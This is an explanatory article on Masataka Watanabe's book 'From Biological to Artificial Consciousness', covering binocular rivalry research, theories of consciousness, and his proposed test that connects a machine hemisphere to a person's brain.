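# Masataka Watanabe's "From Biological to Artificial Consciousness" and its Japanese original

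## The two editions and the experiments they survey

*From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022) is a popular science book by the Japanese neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe about how a brain produces consciousness and whether a machine could have it. It is the extended English version of 脳の意識 機械の意識 ("Brain Consciousness, Machine Consciousness"), published in Japan in 2017. The earlier chapters cover experiments, and the later ones present Watanabe's own proposals, including a test for machine consciousness that connects a machine to a person's brain.

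Watanabe earned a doctorate at the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering in 1998 and is now an associate professor at the university. He spent a sabbatical year at the California Institute of Technology and a decade at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. He worked there with Nikos Logothetis, whom he calls his scientific mentor.

The Tokyo publisher Chuokoron-Shinsha issued the Japanese original in its Chuko Shinsho paperback series. The University of Tokyo's *研究業績*, the laboratory's publication list, gives the subtitle as 脳神経科学の挑戦, roughly "the challenge of neuroscience". In *Career Exploration* (2020), a lecture abstract from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Watanabe expected English and Chinese versions within the year. Springer released the English e-book on 18 May 2022 and the hardcover a day later, in its series The Frontiers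 Collection, and a softcover followed in May 2023. Tony Gonzalez translated the text, which runs to 170 pages with 95 illustrations.

The addition Watanabe singles out is a design for a new brain-machine interface, a device that reads signals from neurons and sends signals to them. He described it in a July 2022 interview with Tada, a freelance writer, for the official website of the manga series *Dragon Ball* (Tada, 2022).

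Between an introduction and an afterword, the English edition has six chapters:

1. The Mystery of Consciousness
2. Pursuing Consciousness in the Brain
3. Manipulation Experiments as the Key to Consciousness Research
4. The Quest for Natural Laws of Consciousness
5. Is Consciousness Information or Algorithm?
6. Brain Consciousness and Machine Consciousness

### Consciousness, the hard problem and the zombie

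Watanabe uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, or what it is like to see, hear or think. In everyday speech, being "conscious of" something often means paying attention to it instead.

Watanabe explained the difference to Tada by comparing a brain with a digital camera. A modern camera can detect a face and focus its lens on it, and a human brain does the same with the eyes. The two are alike in function, but when the brain does this, there is also an experience of seeing the face. That experience is what he means by consciousness.

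Nothing about the brain's parts would lead anyone to expect them to produce experience. A radio is an electrical circuit, and Watanabe assumes there is no sensation of being a radio. He describes a slice of brain under a microscope as just a circuit too. Yet each of us knows from our own case that the brain's circuit comes with experience.

In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers named this difficulty the "hard problem", the question of why and how subjective experience accompanies physical processes in the brain. Other questions about the brain may be very difficult in practice, but scientists know what an answer would look like. For example, they can explain how the brain recognises a face by finding the mechanism responsible, but they can still ask why recognising a face feels like anything.

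Philosophical zombies illustrate the same point. A zombie is an imagined being that looks and behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. Some philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness cannot be purely physical. Others reply that the idea is incoherent, because anything that matched a person in every respect would be conscious too. Watanabe regards the brain as nothing more than an electrical circuit and thinks a machine could be conscious. He uses the zombie to make a more modest point, which does not depend on settling that dispute, that behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine has experiences. He applied this point to two of the androids in *Dragon Ball*, which show fear in battle. Their maker may have programmed this display, or they may have learned to mimic it, so it does not establish whether they feel fear.

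### What binocular rivalry separates

If nobody can observe experience from outside, researchers have to study it indirectly. One way is to keep the stimulus constant, wait for the experience to change, and look for what changes in the brain at the same time. This is possible with binocular rivalry, which one of the book's illustrations shows.

A viewer looks through a device that presents vertical stripes to the left eye and horizontal stripes to the right. The viewer sees only the vertical stripes for a few seconds, then only the horizontal ones, then the vertical ones again. A patchy mixture sometimes appears in between, but the two patterns do not blend into a stable grid. Since the display stays the same and both patterns keep reaching the eyes, the cause of the switching must lie in the viewer.

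*Single units and conscious vision* (Logothetis, 1998) reviewed the older work that ruled out the eyes as the source of rivalry. Rivalry continues when researchers paralyse the muscles inside the eye, and it occurs between afterimages. With practice, viewers can slightly change how often the patterns switch, but they cannot hold one in view for as long as they like.

Robert Fox, Randolph Blake and their collaborators used the motion after-effect to test what happens to the pattern that the viewer does not see during rivalry. After someone has watched steady motion, a still scene seems to drift in the opposite direction. This after-effect was no weaker when rivalry made the moving pattern invisible half the time. It depended on how long the motion was in front of the eye, whether or not the viewer saw it, which suggests that rivalry does not block the hidden pattern early on. After-effects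 of more complex patterns, such as spiral motion, did become weaker, so the brain does not seem to analyse an unseen image fully.

Watanabe uses rivalry to distinguish what the brain processes from what the subject experiences. The brain processes both patterns, but the subject experiences only one at a time, so knowing what a brain is processing is not enough to know what the subject sees.

### What the monkeys reported

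The evidence from single neurons comes from monkeys. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis (1996) trained two macaques to look at a spot of light and press levers to report which way a set of stripes was tilted. Once the animals reported reliably, the researchers mixed in periods of 4 to 12 seconds during which each eye saw a different tilt.

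A monkey could of course press levers at random, so the experiment included several checks:

On some trials the researchers faded out the rivalry and showed both eyes the same stripes, so that there was a correct answer, and the monkeys scored above 95%. The lengths of the phases the monkeys reported followed the same statistical distribution as in humans. Raising the contrast of one eye's stripes also shifted the monkeys' reports in the same way as it shifts human ones.

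The researchers recorded from 101 neurons while the animals performed the task. David Sheinberg and Logothetis later recorded from the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects and faces. In these experiments, the monkeys pulled one lever for a sunburst pattern and another for pictures such as faces, animals and butterflies. They had also learned to pull neither lever when the two images were blended, which discouraged guessing when they saw patches of both.

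The table gives the share of neurons in each area whose activity changed with the monkey's report while the images stayed the same.

| Visual area | Position and role | Neurons that changed with the percept |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | Earliest cortical areas; edges and orientation | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4 | Intermediate; form and colour | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT | Intermediate; motion | 43% |
| Inferior temporal cortex and neighbouring areas | Late; objects and faces | About 90% |

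V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Most neurons there and in V2 kept firing in response to their preferred stripes while the monkey reported seeing the other set. In the temporal lobe, the firing of almost all neurons matched the monkey's report.

Of the 26 V4 neurons in the table that changed, 12 fired most when the monkey saw their preferred tilt, six fired most when that tilt was hidden, and eight had no preferred tilt in ordinary viewing. In the temporal lobe, Logothetis reported no cells that were active only while their stimulus was hidden, and suggested that the brain had already resolved the competition between the two images by this stage. The V1 figure is uncertain because Leopold and Logothetis could not separate V1 from V2 without examining the tissue. They estimated that about half of the 33 cells, or some 16, were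 in V1.

The recordings also changed the account of what competes in rivalry. Nearly all the neurons that received input from only one eye were unaffected by what the monkey saw, so Logothetis concluded that the competition is between two interpretations of the scene, spread over many brain areas, rather than between the eyes. Watanabe's remark to Tada that the two retinas compete is a convenient simplification.

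### Is V1 part of the mechanism?

In human brain scans, however, signals in V1 rose and fell strongly with what people saw during rivalry. Polonsky, Blake and colleagues reported this in *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Several other groups found the same.

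If activity in V1 changes with conscious experience, the mechanism of consciousness may be spread across the whole visual system. Otherwise, it may belong to a privileged set of areas or neurons that excludes much of the visual system. Watanabe calls the second view a modern version of the homunculus, the "little man" in the head.

He suspected that the scans were picking up attention. People tend to pay attention to an image when they see it, so it is hard to determine from a scan whether V1 is responding to the seeing or to the attention. In 2011 Watanabe, Kang Cheng, Logothetis and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that varied visibility and attention separately. *At the edge of awareness* (2012), a research summary from RIKEN, the Japanese institute where Cheng worked, describes the method.

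The team used continuous flash suppression, a technique related to rivalry. One eye sees a faint target and the other sees a busy, constantly changing pattern, which can keep the target out of sight for a long time. To make the target visible, the researchers showed both images to the same eye. To control attention, they asked people in some trials to report whether they could see the target, and in others to follow a rapid stream of letters elsewhere in the display. They tested all four combinations of visibility and attention. The target and the pattern overlapped only partly, so the researchers could use the scans to pick out the patch of V1 that responded to the target.

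In all seven participants, attention had a large effect on that patch of V1, while visibility had no clear or consistent effect. Watanabe told RIKEN that he was surprised to find "zero modulation", since even the monkey studies had found some, and that he did not consider the matter settled.

His caution was justified. Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*, reviewed the experiment and found several weaknesses. Each participant completed only six to nine runs, with one 16-second trial per condition in each run, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed. Participants sorted targets into visible and invisible, but they might have called a faintly visible target invisible. The experimenters had also inserted brief visible targets into the invisible blocks and invisible targets into the visible blocks, which would shrink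 any difference between the two conditions.

Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and David Heeger ran a very similar experiment in 2013 with many more trials, about 250 per condition compared with about 90. They did find an effect of visibility. V1 was no more active when the target was hidden than when the busy pattern appeared alone, but it was significantly more active when the target was visible. Sterzer and colleagues found this convincing, though they noted that the effect was small compared with both the effect of attention and the effect of visibility on later visual areas.

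More recent recordings support the same conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, imaged about 3,000 orientation-tuned neurons in V1 of two macaques. Showing the busy pattern to the other eye reduced the neurons' combined response to a grating by 84% in one animal and 61% in the other. A computer program could still identify the grating's orientation from the remaining activity, with 82% and 90% accuracy against 8% for guessing. Watanabe kept both images and changed only which eye received them, whereas Chen and colleagues compared a grating shown with the busy pattern to a grating shown alone. Part of the drop they measured may therefore come from the presence of a second image, regardless of what the monkey saw.

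Attention also does not seem to explain the whole gap between signals from scans and from single neurons. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* (2022) cites work by Alexander Maier and colleagues, who measured both kinds of signal in V1 of alert monkeys using the same procedure. The signals still diverged, so differences in task or species cannot be the reason. Blood oxygen and neuronal firing may reflect different things.

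A change in V1 also does not necessarily mean that V1 takes part in experience. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) found a small suppression effect in V1 in both awake macaques and anaesthetised ones, which presumably saw nothing.

The strict 2011 claim that visibility makes no difference to V1 therefore looks wrong. The broader idea that V1 contributes little to visual experience is still open, and Watanabe has kept pursuing it. In his 2020 lecture, he cited a study arguing that V1 in mice is not part of the circuitry critical for visual perception. The University of Tokyo list, which includes work from 2026, still marks that study as "in revision".

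### From recording to intervention

All the experiments so far show that some activity accompanies an experience, but not whether it produces the experience. The monkey data make it easy to see why the title of the book's third chapter describes manipulation experiments as the key to consciousness research.

A neuron in the temporal lobe that fires whenever the monkey reports a face might be part of the experience of seeing the face. Its firing might instead help determine which image the monkey sees, before any experience occurs, or it might come afterwards and help the monkey remember the face or pull the lever. A recording looks much the same in each case. Logothetis similarly acknowledged that the neurons in early visual areas that followed the percept might mediate perception or merely reflect a choice made in higher areas. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to switch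 the activity on or off and see whether the experience changes.

Interventions can mislead too. Scans have shown that prefrontal areas, at the front of the brain, become active when a person's perception switches. According to IRCN, a neuroscience centre at the University of Tokyo, earlier studies inhibited those areas with magnetic pulses through the skull. Perception stayed about as stable as before, so the researchers concluded that the prefrontal activity was only a consequence of the switch. Takamitsu Watanabe, a researcher at the centre and not the book's author, later timed the pulses to the state of each person's brain and did find effects, so the earlier pulses had apparently come at the wrong moments.

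A positive result is also hard to interpret. Cutting the optic nerve abolishes sight, but nobody concludes that visual experience takes place in the optic nerve. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that there is no evident strategy for telling what merely correlates with consciousness from what constitutes it. Intervention can rule out neurons that make no difference to consciousness, but it is less clear that it can identify the ones that constitute it.

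A later experiment from Watanabe's group illustrates what intervention can do at present. *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* (Saeedi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Watanabe as senior author, appeared two years after the English edition, so it is not part of the book's evidence. It concerns an illusion called neon colour spreading. Mice saw sets of thin white circles on a black background, with some segments coloured grey. To human viewers, the grey seems to leak into the empty space between the circles and form moving bars that look darker than black, although there are no bars on the screen.

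The researchers compared this with two other displays, one with real moving bars and one with the same changing grey segments but with white rings added around each circle. The rings stopped the grey from appearing to spread, so the illusion disappeared.

Of 520 neurons in V1 of six mice, 57% responded to both the real and the illusory bars, 40% only to the real ones and 3% only to the illusory ones. The display with the extra rings produced no response, although its grey segments changed in the same way. The team had also placed the illusory dark bars where the real display had light ones, and the neurons' rhythm shifted accordingly, by an average of 178 degrees, almost exactly half a cycle.

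The neurons might simply have been responding to the circles. To test this, the researchers used 13 more mice and selected 234 neurons whose patch of the visual field contained almost none of the circles. Of these, 104 still responded to the illusion.

The response to the illusion was also late, at about 99 milliseconds compared with 66 for real bars. The delay would make sense if the signal had to travel to higher visual areas and back. To test this, the team used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. In six mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons in two higher areas, disrupting activity there while recording from V1. The response to the illusory bars fell, but the response to real bars did not. This showed that the higher areas contribute to V1's response to the illusion, which recording alone could not have shown.

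The effect was modest, with a p-value of 0.04 from 85 neurons. The researchers also could not match the inhibited neurons to the recorded ones by location in the visual field, and they did not rule out that signals arriving from the eyes already carry some of the illusion.

The experiment did not establish whether the mice saw the bars. As a substitute for a report, the team measured the animals' pupils, which widened by about 6% for the illusory dark bars, narrowed by about 8% for the real light ones and stayed steady for the display with the extra rings. This is consistent with the mice seeing the illusion, but pupils can react without any experience. The intervention also fell short of what the third chapter's title calls for, because it changed the firing of neurons in V1 but the researchers did not test whether it changed what the mice saw. As a next step, Saeedi and colleagues suggest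 training mice to report brightness directly.

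## Natural laws of consciousness, and whether consciousness is information or an algorithm

Even if researchers learned from interventions exactly which neural activity produces an experience, the hard problem would remain. In the book's fourth chapter, Watanabe looks for an answer in a natural law of consciousness, a basic and testable rule linking some feature of neural activity to subjective experience. In the fifth, he considers whether that feature might be the information the activity holds or the algorithm it carries out.

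### The argument for a natural law

Watanabe summarised the argument in Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, a magazine article and interview from 2022. It has four steps:

1. Every scientific theory, traced back far enough, rests on natural laws that the theory itself does not explain.
2. A science of consciousness will need a natural law too.
3. This law will link some aspect of neural dynamics to subjective experience, and experiments must be able to check it.
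4. Once scientists accept such a law, the hard problem no longer stands in their way.

His example of a natural law is the constancy of the speed of light. If a passenger on a train moving at 100 km/h throws a ball forward at 20 km/h, someone beside the track will measure the ball's speed as about 120 km/h. But if the passenger shines a torch, both of them will measure the light's speed as about 300,000 km/s. Einstein made this a starting assumption of special relativity in 1905 and deduced consequences such as moving clocks running slow. He did not explain why light behaves this way, and physicists accepted the theory because its consequences matched their measurements.

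Watanabe wants a law of consciousness to be tested the way Arthur Eddington tested relativity. In 1919, British expeditions photographed stars close to the Sun during a total eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight passing the Sun's edge by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's physics. The main results were about 1.6 arcseconds from the island of Príncipe and 2.0 from Sobral in Brazil, both closer to Einstein's figure than to the Newtonian one.

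Strictly speaking, Eddington tested general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. Other experiments are more directly about the speed of light. But the comparison shows how scientists can test a law by deriving something measurable from it, even if they cannot explain the law.

It also shows how consciousness differs, since anyone can measure a star's position on a photographic plate but only the subject has access to an experience. Watanabe's solution is to connect a machine to one's own brain. He argues that testing a law also requires machines because experimenters cannot freely rebuild a living brain to see which feature matters. He calls this approach "analysis by synthesis" and compares it to the invention of the aeroplane, which might never have happened on an airless moon because nobody could have tested a prototype there.

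The first step of the argument is sound, though a law that is basic today may not stay basic. In the early 17th century, Kepler described the orbits of the planets with laws he couldn't derive from anything deeper, and Newton later derived them from gravity. A law of consciousness could also be useful even if it is later derived from a deeper one.

The second step is more doubtful. The theory of digestion rests on the laws of physics and chemistry, with no separate law of digestion. Many scientists once thought life needed a special principle, until biochemistry made one unnecessary, and consciousness might turn out the same way. David Chalmers replies that biologists had to explain what living things do, such as growing and reproducing, which a mechanism can explain, whereas the hard problem is not about what the brain does. This reply supports Watanabe's second step, but only for people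 who already think the hard problem is genuine.

### Whether the hard problem disappears

Chalmers had called for laws of this kind two decades before the Japanese edition, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) and *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He named them psychophysical laws. He proposed treating experience as 19th-century physicists had treated electric charge. They could not explain electricity and magnetism in mechanical terms, so they accepted charge as a basic feature of the world with its own laws.

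Chalmers, unlike Watanabe, concludes from this that experience is something over and above the physical, a position he calls naturalistic dualism. He argues that if it takes an extra law to get from brain activity to experience, then the physical facts alone do not guarantee experience. The same physical world without that law would be a world of zombies.

Watanabe has described in several ways how a natural law of consciousness would affect the hard problem. In his 2020 lecture at OIST, the Okinawa institute, he said that new laws of nature may allow scientists to "overcome" it. He told Research Features that "both the explanatory gap and the hard problem vanish into thin air" once scientists acknowledge that they need a law. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), an article for a Japanese philosophy of science journal, he argued that such laws can bridge the gap.

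These claims differ in strength, and the argument supports only the weaker ones. A confirmed law would let scientists predict which neural activity comes with which experience, but it would not explain why. The hard problem would then have the same status as the question of why the speed of light is constant, which physicists can leave unanswered and still do physics. So Watanabe accepts the hard problem and moves on, rather than dissolving it. The problem also can't vanish as soon as scientists admit that they need a law, because they would still have to find one.

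The proposed law is also in some tension with his view that the brain is nothing more than an electrical circuit. If the law is as basic as he suggests, a complete description of the circuit would leave something out, which is what Chalmers claims. Watanabe could avoid this by saying that the experience and the neural process are the same thing, as water and H₂O are. No law of nature is needed to connect those two. But then the comparison with the speed of light would no longer fit, since the law about light does not identify one thing with another.

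This dispute may matter little to experimenters, since Watanabe and Chalmers could run the same experiments. Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* separates two worries. One is that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have a theory of it. The other is that their access to consciousness is so limited that they may struggle to choose between competing theories. Watanabe's argument gives scientists a reason to accept the mystery but does not help them choose between theories, and there are at least two very different proposals for what the law should be about.

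### Information as the basis of the law

One proposal is Chalmers's double-aspect principle, which holds that information has both a physical and an experienced aspect. By information he means a set of possible states and the differences between them, whatever the states are about. For example, people can arrange the colours they see along three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and the visual system also encodes colour along three dimensions. According to the principle, the same information structure exists physically in the brain and in experience. Chalmers described the idea as speculative.

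A simple thermostat has three states, which turn on the heating, turn on the cooling or do nothing. These states are information in Chalmers's sense, so if all information has an experienced aspect, there is something it is like to be a thermostat. Chalmers was willing to consider this. He suggested that its experience would be extremely simple, perhaps like seeing a uniform field of black, white or grey, with no thought or sense of self. Many readers see this as a reason to reject the principle, since it would imply that almost everything has experience.

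Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, sets a stricter condition. Information counts only to the extent that a system holds it as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Tononi calls the amount of such information Φ (phi).

A simplified example uses two switches, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each switch takes the position the other just had. Someone who knows both positions can work out both positions at the next tick, which is 2 bits of information. Someone who knows only one switch's position cannot predict that switch's next position, so the separate parts hold 0 bits and all 2 bits belong to the whole. If each switch simply kept its own position, each part would hold 1 bit about its own future, and the whole would add nothing. The actual theory uses a more elaborate calculation, based on the way of dividing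 the system that makes the least difference.

Integrated information theory gives a reason for Watanabe's contrast between a camera and a brain. A camera's sensor can be in an astronomical number of states, but each of its light detectors works independently, so the sensor has no integrated information. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose it remain conscious. This also fits the theory, because the cerebellum's circuits work largely in parallel with little connection between them.

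But odd cases remain. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a suitably wired network of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious.

According to the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, the theory requires integrated information to be present in the physical hardware. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a leading supporter of the theory, holds that today's digital computers have very little of it. So he thinks they could not be conscious whatever program they ran, even a simulation of a whole brain, although hardware with a different physical organisation could be. Watanabe's proposed machine is a simulated network of neurons, so if Koch is right, it would have no experience on an ordinary computer, however accurate the simulation.

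Binocular rivalry creates another difficulty for a law about information. During rivalry the brain holds information about both patterns, but the person sees only one. Something must explain why only some of the information in a brain is part of what the person sees. Tononi answers that only the information in the most integrated part of the brain counts. Chalmers connects experience with information available to control behaviour. Both answers add a condition about how the brain is organised or what it does with the information.

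### Watanabe's candidate, the generative model

Watanabe proposes that consciousness emerges from a neural algorithm. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, distinct from the data it works on and the result it produces. To multiply 12 by 15, one person might add 15 twelve times and another might add 10 × 15 to 2 × 15. Both get 180 from the same numbers, but they use different algorithms. A law about neural algorithms would make experience depend on the procedure.

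MinD in a Device (2019), a press release from a Tokyo company that Watanabe co-founded to pursue the ideas in his book, calls the algorithm a "generative model", which produces a virtual reality inside the brain. His University of Tokyo faculty page, *Unraveling the Neural Mechanism of Consciousness via Development of Machine Consciousness*, gives the generative model only as an example of a "working hypothesis". The laboratory has continued in this direction, and the university's publication list includes two conference papers from 2025 on networks based on the wiring of the fruit fly. The researchers trained one network to predict its future input and the other as an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input.

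The company credits the idea to researchers including David Mumford and Mitsuo Kawato, who published models of this kind in the early 1990s. In vision, it is difficult to work out what is in front of the eyes from the image they receive, because different scenes can produce the same image, such as a small object nearby and a large one far away. Calculating the image from a known object is much easier. A generative model does both. Bottom-up processing estimates the object from the input, and top-down processing predicts the input that object would produce. The model uses the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual input, to improve its estimate.

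Suppose a model estimates the brightness of a lamp using the internal rule that each unit of brightness produces 2 units of signal at the eye. The actual signal is 10, and the model's first estimate of the brightness is 3. In each round, the model multiplies its estimate by 2 to predict the signal, subtracts the prediction from the actual signal, and adds a quarter of this error to the estimate.

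| Round | Estimated brightness | Predicted signal | Actual signal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The error halves each time, and the estimate approaches 5, the brightness that would produce a signal of 10. A realistic model would estimate many features at several levels at once. It would also learn by slowly adjusting its internal rules, such as the factor of 2, when they keep producing errors.

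One reason for choosing this algorithm is that it covers both waking experience and dreams. If the signal from the eye stops, the model can still use its estimate to generate a predicted signal, so it can produce an inner scene that matches nothing outside. According to MinD in a Device, input from the senses keeps the brain's virtual reality in step with the world while a person is awake, and this constraint is gone during sleep.

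Binocular rivalry also fits this account. Jakob Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston proposed in 2008 that the brain settles on one explanation of its input at a time, because vertical and horizontal stripes are very unlikely to occupy the same place. The viewer sees the pattern that the current explanation predicts. The signal from the other eye still reaches the cortex, where it remains as unexplained error until it tips the brain towards the other explanation. This would explain why the brain processes a pattern that the person does not see. It does not establish that running the algorithm produces the experience, since the brain could use a generative model to choose between the patterns but produce the experience in some other way.

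Requiring a generative model also seems to exclude the thermostat, which responds to the temperature but does not predict its sensor reading from a model of the room. How much this helps depends on how simple a generative model can be.

### Objections to the algorithm

The lamp calculation takes only a few lines of code, and few people would say that a computer running it is conscious. Navigation software does something similar when it predicts a vehicle's position, compares the prediction with a sensor reading and corrects itself. MinD in a Device planned to use its own generative model for reading medical scans and saw a market in self-driving vehicles. It also stated that a machine with a generative model can have a "neutral" consciousness, one without any particular person's memories. Taken literally, that statement could also apply to the medical software.

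Watanabe's plans for a conscious machine require far more than this. He would give a network of simulated neurons the wiring of a human brain and train it until its activity resembles the noisy activity of a mammal's brain. If consciousness requires these features, the law must include more than the generative model. If they only indicate that the network has learned the right algorithm, much simpler programs may still be conscious. Watanabe could accept that simple programs have some very faint experience, but Chalmers can say the same about the thermostat, so the algorithm would lose its advantage over information.

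The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and colleagues proposed that generating information, for example from a generative model, is sufficient for consciousness. This related proposal has met the same kind of resistance. Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, describes generating information as the ability to compress information and later decompress it to suit current purposes. Wiese treats this ability as a feature that many theories of consciousness could share, but does not accept that it is sufficient. A generative model could likewise be a necessary but insufficient part of the mechanism in Watanabe's account, in which case a machine with one might have no experience.

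It can also be unclear which algorithm a system is running. Percy (2024) examines this arbitrariness in algorithmic theories of consciousness. In the lamp example, the new estimate is the old estimate plus a quarter of the error. With *b* for the old estimate and *s* for the signal, the rule is *b* + ¼(*s* − 2*b*), which simplifies to ½*b* + ¼*s*, or half the old estimate plus a quarter of the signal. The simplified rule gives the same number in every round but involves no prediction or error. If the law requires a generative model, it has to specify whether a system described by the simplified rule has one.

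The usual reply is that an algorithm has to match the causes and effects inside the system. Chalmers defends a similar condition for computation in general. On this view, a brain runs a generative model only if predictions and errors exist in it as distinct signals, each with its own effects. Experimenters can look for such signals. Saeedi and colleagues found that disrupting higher visual areas in mice weakened V1's response to illusory bars. This would be expected if those areas send predictions down to V1, although other kinds of feedback could have the same effect. The reply also makes the two candidates more alike, because integrated information theory is also about the causal connections inside a system.

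A different objection is that no algorithm is enough for consciousness. Watanabe told Tada that most scientists expect a machine to be conscious if it reproduces the brain's circuits well enough. This assumes what Percy calls substrate-neutrality, the idea that any material will do if it can run the algorithm well enough. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, disputes this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that computation may not be sufficient for consciousness, which may depend on being alive.

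Seth accepts generative models and is one of the best-known supporters of the view that perception is the brain's best prediction of what causes its sensory input. But he thinks the brain's most basic predictions are about the body and serve to keep it alive by regulating things like heartbeat and temperature. He also doubts that anyone can separate the brain's "software" from its "hardware" as they can with a computer, because a neuron is a living cell that has to maintain itself, and this affects how it signals. A computer could simulate all of this without being alive.

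In his best-known argument for the other side, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout. If experience faded, the person would go on sincerely describing bright colours while seeing almost nothing, which Chalmers finds very implausible. He concludes that experience depends on the brain's organisation, not its material. Seth can reply that such chips may be impossible, because matching everything a neuron does might require another living cell.

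Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, points out that it is often unclear what kind of link between biology and consciousness would rule out conscious AI. For example, consciousness may have evolved to keep animals alive and still not require a living body in every case. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

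Watanabe told Research Features that if the simulated network needs a body, he could give it a virtual one. The network could then predict and control a body, as Seth thinks a conscious brain does, but the hardware running it would still not have to keep itself alive.

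## Testing a machine's consciousness with one's own brain

To find out whether consciousness requires a generative model, a brain's wiring or a body, Watanabe would build machines with and without these features and see which are conscious. This would put his analysis by synthesis into practice.

To test the hypothesis that experience comes from a generative model, an experimenter would ideally remove the top-down predictions from a brain, leave everything else in place, and see whether experience disappeared. The mouse experiment with illusory bars partly did this by disrupting two higher visual areas, but those areas also have other functions. In a simulated brain, the experimenter could simply change the program and compare the two versions. In his 2020 lecture at OIST, Watanabe said that repeating this cycle of hypothesis and experiment could turn consciousness research into "proper science".

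The cycle only works if there is some way to tell which version is conscious.

### Why observation from outside is not enough

On his University of Tokyo faculty page, Watanabe rules out two methods of testing a machine for consciousness. The first is to observe its behaviour, which would be the same if the machine were a zombie. The second is to inspect its internal mechanism. An engineer could trace every signal in a network and confirm that it runs a generative model, but could conclude that it is conscious only by assuming that generative models produce consciousness, which is the hypothesis under test.

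The same reasoning applies to other people. Nobody has felt a friend's pain, yet few doubt that friends feel pain, because their brains and behaviour are like ours. Evidence from outside can therefore support a belief that something is conscious without proving it. Such evidence is weaker for a machine, which may resemble a person in only some respects. Watanabe relies on it too, since he would check that his network recognises objects and has brain-like activity before connecting it to anyone.

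The remaining option is to connect the machine to one's own brain, an idea that comes from research on people with split brains.

### What Sperry found

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga at the California Institute of Technology began testing patients whose corpus callosum had been cut to treat severe epilepsy. The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Sperry shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for this research.

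The experiments depend on how the brain is wired. Both eyes send information from the right of the point a person is looking at to the left hemisphere, and information from the left of it to the right hemisphere. The left hemisphere also controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. If a patient stares at a dot and a picture flashes on one side, too briefly for the eyes to move, only one hemisphere receives it.

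de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, review the results. When a picture appeared on the right, patients could name it or point to it with the right hand. When it appeared on the left, they seemed unaware that there had been anything to see, but the left hand could pick out the matching object. The same happened with touch, as patients could name an object in the right hand but not one in the left. Most patients also could not say whether two pictures matched if there was one on each side, though they could if both were on the same side.

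One patient, known as Joe, saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His spoken comments showed he had no idea why. In another experiment, Donald and Valerie MacKay flashed a number on Joe's left and trained him to play a guessing game with himself. He guessed aloud and pointed up or down with his left hand to signal a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number all along and only had trouble saying it, so the game may not show two minds communicating, even though it looks that way.

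Nebes (1971), a Caltech thesis, states a view many researchers held at the time, that the operation leaves each hemisphere aware only of the opposite side of the world. Watanabe starts from this view.

### The test step by step

The test would replace one hemisphere with a machine. If the machine took the place of the right hemisphere, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Engineers build a machine hemisphere that carries out the proposed mechanism of consciousness, such as a generative model.
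2. Surgeons cut the fibres between the person's hemispheres and insert a brain-machine interface, which connects the left hemisphere to the machine.
3. The machine processes the left half of the visual field, and the living hemisphere processes the right half.
4. The person looks at a scene and notes whether they see only the right half or both halves as a single view.

Watanabe told Tada that he would begin with laboratory animals but intends in the end to try it on himself.

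If the person sees both halves, he concludes that the machine is conscious and that its consciousness has joined the person's own. This conclusion depends on four premises:

1. **Each hemisphere can be conscious without the other.** This is Sperry's interpretation of the split-brain results.
2. **In an intact brain, each hemisphere produces the experience of its own half of the visual field.** Neither merely displays what the other sends. Watanabe calls this a "master-master" arrangement and describes it as a widely held assumption.
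3. **The interface imitates the natural connections between the hemispheres.** The machine must not feed the living hemisphere a ready-made picture that a biological hemisphere would never send.
4. **The person can tell whether they are experiencing the machine's half.**

The second premise is the most important. Watanabe assumes that the hemispheres are like two projectors that each light half of a screen, so that if both halves are lit, both projectors must be working. If instead a single projector lit the whole screen and a computer sent it the picture for the left half, a picture on the left would show only that the computer had sent a file.

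### What the results would show

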